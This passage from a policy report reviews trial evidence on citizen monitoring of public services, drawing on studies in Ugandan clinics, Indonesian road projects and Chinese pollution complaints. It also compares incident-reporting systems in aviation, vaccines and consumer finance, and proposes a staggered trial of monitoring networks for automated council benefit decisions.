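Stopping a system quickly also did not guarantee that anyone got their money back. Robodebt took three years to end, but its victims then received refunds on a large scale. IMY closed the Swedish case without asking what had happened to the parents the profile had wrongly flagged.

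## What trials and older reporting systems show

Eight disputes cannot show what would have happened if nobody had complained. A randomised trial could estimate this by comparing places with and without a monitoring network. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for public-sector AI, although researchers have tested some of the tools. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether child protection workers could consult an algorithm when deciding which cases to investigate. Access to it reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21 percent. Withdrawing such a tool because of a mistaken warning could therefore cause harm. The trial did not examine outside monitoring.

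The closest evidence comes from trials in which citizens monitored clinics, roads and village projects, and from reporting systems used for decades in other fields.

### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

In 2005 Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson began a trial in 50 rural Ugandan clinics, where about half the staff were absent on a typical day. In the areas served by half of the clinics, local organisations held one meeting for residents, one for staff, and one at which both groups agreed on a plan. They also handed out report cards comparing the clinic with others. *Power to the People* (2009) reports that a year later people used these clinics much more and fewer children died. Under-five mortality was 97 per 1,000 births, compared with 144 around the other clinics, according to *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers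 who run such trials. Four years after the trial began, under-five mortality was still 23 percent lower than around the other clinics.

A second trial, in 25 other clinics, repeated the meetings without the report cards and found little effect. Residents who had seen the cards mostly chose problems that staff or patients could solve themselves, such as absences and opening hours, while those who had not mostly asked for money and medicines that had to come from elsewhere. This suggests that frontline organisations need a department's performance figures as well as a meeting with its officials. But the second trial was small, and clinics were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

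Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, followed the original design in a much larger trial, with 187 health centres and 7,288 households. After 20 months, the quality of care and patients' satisfaction had each improved by less than 0.1 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call even an effect of 0.2 weak. The meetings did not change how often people used the centres, how closely they monitored staff or how many children died.

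Part of the explanation may be that fewer children were dying in Uganda by the time of the later trial. National under-five mortality fell from 117 per 1,000 in 2004 to 59 in 2014, which left fewer deaths that a better-run clinic could easily prevent. A trial in Sierra Leone, where the rate had been 145, also reduced child deaths. Chance may have played a part too, because the first trial had only 25 clinics in each group.

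Residents in the later trial also had little power over staff. Fewer than a fifth of households in the villages concerned had heard of the meetings, and those who attended could not discipline a nurse who missed work. Raffler and colleagues think staff improved slightly because they had seen their own results or felt watched. The effect on quality was nearly twice as large where local government officials came to the meetings. These officials could discipline staff, but they chose which meetings to attend, so they may have gone where clinics would have improved anyway.

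If initial performance matters as much for benefits systems as it seems to for clinics, a network will achieve the most where a system makes many avoidable mistakes. HMRC's travel-data checks, which were wrong about most of the people they flagged, would have been a better target than a system with an error rate of 1 percent.

### Audits and invitations in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) compared official audits with public participation in 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads with government money. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what each road had cost, and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. On average, about 24 percent of the money was missing.

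Some villages learned before construction that government auditors would certainly visit, compared with the usual 4 percent chance of an audit. This reduced the share of project money that went missing by eight percentage points. In other villages, researchers sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project leaders accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but the missing share barely changed on average.

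The invitations reduced missing wages but not missing materials, a difference the averages don't show. Villagers probably had a personal stake in the wages and left it to others to check the materials. Benefit claimants similarly have a strong reason to pursue their own payments but little reason to investigate the department's error rate. Anonymous comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools distributed them. Otherwise, village heads could make sure the forms went to their supporters.

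In *Monitoring Corruption*, a reanalysis that shares the original study's main title, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) looked separately at villages with and without audits. The table shows the average share of spending that was missing. "Invitations" includes villages that also received comment forms.

| | No audit | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations sent through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

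The invitations worked almost as well as an audit in villages where no audit was coming, but added nothing where one was. Villagers who expected auditors were less likely to attend the meetings or raise problems, perhaps because they thought the auditors would find them anyway. The reanalysis came long after the trial and divides the villages into fairly small groups, so it is weaker evidence than Olken's main result. It is still a good reason not to conclude from the overall average that public participation is useless.

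### Voice and teeth

*Social Accountability* (Fox, 2015) argues that such trials often test a weak version of citizen monitoring. The review draws mainly on 25 quantitative evaluations and divides projects into two types. "Tactical" projects give people local information in the hope that they will use it to pressure officials. "Strategic" projects also make it safer to complain, connect people in different places, and strengthen the state's capacity to respond. Fox calls citizen action "voice" and the state's capacity to respond "teeth". He finds mixed results for tactical projects and more promising ones for strategic projects.

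The reasoning is that complaining takes time and may invite reprisals, so people do it when they expect a response. An inspector with formal powers needs information from the public and may need its support against colleagues who would rather do nothing.

An Indian trial that Fox cites resembles advice work. Officials ignored most poor people who applied for food ration cards. Applicants who also filed a formal information request about their application's status consistently succeeded, and only bribery was as effective. The information law allowed small fines for officials who did not comply, and the researchers suspected that officials also worried about their chances of promotion.

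Fox argues that the Indonesian audits already combined pressure from citizens with official oversight, while others take the result to show that auditors work better than citizens. The audits rarely led to official penalties, but the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so a dishonest project leader had to face his neighbours.

The reanalysis complicates Fox's argument, because invitations had no further effect in villages that were also audited. It does not refute the argument, since every audited village was due to hear the results in public and the trial therefore cannot separate fear of the auditors from fear of the neighbours. A bigger weakness is that Fox classified the projects after their results were known, when it is tempting to find a strategy behind every success. He accepts that his examples do not prove the general claim. *Does incorporating participation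 and accountability improve development outcomes?* (Waddington and Sonnenfeld, 2019), a later review of 35 programmes, found that putting users in direct contact with service providers often improved access to services.

### Reports that officials said they had not seen

The trial that most resembles a monitoring network took place in 91 villages around a Ugandan national park. The park gives each village a share of its ticket income for a project, such as buying goats, but local governments handle the money and much of it used to disappear. In *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability*, Buntaine and Daniels (2020) randomly chose 46 of the villages for monitoring. Residents learned which project the park had approved and how much money it had allocated, then reported on progress through an automated phone service. The researchers combined the answers into monthly reports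 that highlighted villages where most respondents saw a problem. The park's chief warden certified four of these reports, and his staff delivered them by hand to the chief administrator of each district, who could discipline the officials responsible.

The monitored villages did no better than the others, although the monitoring looks promising by Fox's standard. The park had approved only 75 percent of the projects that inspectors found in the monitored villages, compared with 88 percent elsewhere. All three administrators said they had not seen the reports, although the park had confirmation that they had received them. One said his assistant had told him "there was nothing big to attend to".

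The same administrators did act on direct complaints. In Kahurire, residents knew from the phone messages that the park had allocated 23 million shillings to their village. When the subcounty chief told them to expect 15 million, they called the park. The park alerted the district, and the administrator fired the chief. Two similar cases came up in interviews, in which residents complained openly and as a group. The monthly reports had contained equally bad news about all three projects.

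Buntaine and Daniels suspect that the administrators avoided the reports because knowing about a problem would have obliged them to fix it. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on three recipients and three complaints, and nobody randomised how residents complained. The lesson for a monitoring network is that officials can easily ignore a monthly summary. The network should attach a few documented cases to each summary, with the clients' permission, and name the official who has to answer by a certain date.

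A much larger experiment in China tested whether complaints work better when they are public. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, used the government's automatic emissions data on 24,620 industrial plants. When randomly chosen plants broke pollution limits, volunteers complained either privately, to the regulator or the company, or publicly, on the social network Weibo. Over eight months, public complaints reduced violations by more than 60 percent and private ones by about 25 percent. Adding ten likes and shares to a public post made an on-site investigation nearly 65 percent more likely.

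The regulators already had the emissions data, so they learned from the complaints only that someone cared. The results are some of the best evidence that publicity can cause officials to act, which the histories of Robodebt and similar scandals cannot establish. They also show that private complaints can work. However, these regulators were policing factories, whereas a benefits department often has to correct its own mistakes. Chinese local officials also have strong reasons to fear public anger, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

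### Aviation, vaccines and consumer finance

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They reported the incident to their airline, which warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then changed the rules so that pilots given such a clearance stay at their last assigned altitude until they reach a published section of the route.

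That change followed a crash, although a report could have prompted it. To get such reports to the right people, the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 and asked NASA to run it. Experienced pilots and air traffic controllers read the reports, remove the names and send alerts to whoever can correct the fault. NASA cannot order a change, so the FAA, an airport or an airline has to act. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty.

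Vaccine regulators have more direct power. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) jointly read reports of suspected side effects. By July 1999 they had 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in babies given RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine. Babies had received about 1.5 million doses, and officials calculated that 14 to 16 such cases would occur by chance in the week after vaccination.

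The reports therefore did not exceed the expected number. But officials knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, and early results from other studies also suggested a risk. The CDC recommended postponing further doses that month, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Officials could interpret the 15 reports only because they knew how many doses babies had received and how common the condition was without the vaccine. Similarly, Bayer withdrew its cholesterol drug cerivastatin in 2001, after the FDA had received reports of 31 American deaths from severe muscle breakdown.

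The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) passes each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which has to respond. Each customer gets an answer, but the company may treat a widespread fault as a series of unrelated cases. Dai and colleagues argue that this arrangement limits what the complaint database can achieve. As far as they know, its findings have never led to further enforcement or legislation, even though academics have found troubling patterns in the data.

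The bureau, however, says it uses complaints to choose which companies to examine, to enforce the law and to write rules. Credit reporting is a likely example. In January 2022 the bureau analysed complaints about the three largest credit reporting companies and criticised how rarely they gave people relief. Three years later it ordered one of them, Equifax, to pay $15 million for failing to investigate disputes properly. The case concerned the same subject as the complaints, but they may not have started it, since the bureau also inspects companies itself. The claim that complaints never led to enforcement is probably too strong, although outsiders can seldom see which complaint, if any, opened an investigation.

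The bureau also shows how quickly a reporting system can lose the enforcement behind it. In February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop most supervision and enforcement. Consumers could still file complaints, and the database kept growing, but the bureau did much less to act on them.

### Incident databases for AI

The best-known collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, and an OECD monitor, which automatically gathers news headlines. A project at MIT classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database.

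One entry describes the New Orleans police using facial recognition software that the city had banned, but not how often the software identified the wrong person. Most entries are news events, so the number of entries also depends on which stories journalists cover. A claimant who loses £45 a week is therefore unlikely to appear unless thousands of others lose it too.

The operators of these databases cannot order a public body to change anything, and no public body has to answer an entry. The databases are still useful for research. An adviser who suspects a new fraud model could search for earlier trouble with the same supplier, and a council could do so before signing a contract. For a database to become part of a correction system, its operators would have to send each entry to a named authority and publish the reply.

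### What carries over to benefits

A vaccine regulator has several advantages that a network monitoring benefits usually lacks. Public bodies could supply most of them without new technology.

| What the vaccine regulator has | The usual position with a benefits system | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A named product with a batch number | The claimant may not know that software was involved, and an update can change it overnight | The system's name and version on every decision letter |
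| A count of doses | The department may not publish how many people the system checked | Monthly counts of people checked, flagged and stopped |
| A background rate of illness | Nobody knows how often staff would make the same mistake without the system | Regular re-examination of random decisions, with and without the system |
| Doctors with a legal duty to report certain events | Advisers report if they have time | Payment for advice organisations, and a duty on the department's own staff |
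| Power to stop the product | The department judges its own system | An outside body that can order a suspension |

The last row is the hardest to fill because it requires legislation and a government willing to be overruled. Without it, a benefits network is more like the aviation system than the vaccine one, since it can send good information to people who may not use it. Even the aviation comparison is favorable, because pilots share the danger they report and an airline that ignores a fault can lose an aircraft, while an official who ignores a faulty benefit rule keeps her own income.

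A benefits department can often repay the people it harmed, whereas a regulator cannot undo a vaccination. A single case can also prove that a benefits rule is faulty, as with the cleaner's pay dates, while a single illness after a vaccination may be a coincidence.

A council could give social workers almost the same protection that pilots have by promising not to discipline those who promptly report an honest mistake made with a transcription tool.

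### A trial that could settle the question

English councils run their own schemes to reduce council tax for people on low incomes, and many automate part of the work. Suppose 24 councils join a trial in which a lottery decides the order in which they get a monitoring network. None has one for the first six months, and then six councils get one every six months until all 24 are covered. Staggering the start is easier to defend than leaving some councils out for good, and it suits a charity that could not train advisers in 24 places at once.

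A trial would do better to measure the share of refusals, cuts and cancellations that were wrong and that the council had still not corrected three months later. This share falls if a network prevents mistakes or gets them corrected sooner. The number of reports would be a poor measure, because a network will raise it even if nothing else improves. Every six months, independent reviewers would re-examine 100 randomly chosen decisions per council without knowing which councils had a network. That makes 12,000 decisions over two and a half years. At 45 minutes each, the reviews would take 9,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person.

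The trial mainly compares councils that have a network with councils still waiting for one in the same half year. A recession or a change in the law would affect both groups, so neither should be mistaken for an effect of the network. If 10 percent of decisions would be wrong and uncorrected without a network, the trial would have nearly a 90 percent chance of detecting a fall to 7 percent, but only a little better than an even chance of detecting a fall to 8 percent. These figures assume that councils' usual rates differ by about three percentage points and otherwise rise and fall together.

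The reviewers would have to tell councils about the mistakes they found, because it would be wrong to leave a family without money for the sake of an experiment. This would help the waiting councils too, so the trial would measure what a network adds to regular sampling. The researchers should also record who opened each network report and what that person did. Otherwise, as in the villages around the park, a disappointing result could mean either that the warnings were useless or that nobody read them.

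The main threat to validity is that councils share software. If advisers in one council find a fault and the supplier repairs it for every customer, the waiting councils improve too, and the network can appear to have had no effect even though it worked. Introducing the network to all of a supplier's customers at once would avoid this, but with only a few suppliers, chance could easily distort the comparison. A better approach would follow the Chinese experiment, in which volunteers targeted 95 percent of the plants in some cities and 70 percent in others to test whether the complaints also affected plants that nobody had targeted. Here, the lottery could give an early network to most of one supplier's customers and only a few of another's. If waiting councils improved more when they shared a supplier with many early councils, the repairs were probably spreading.
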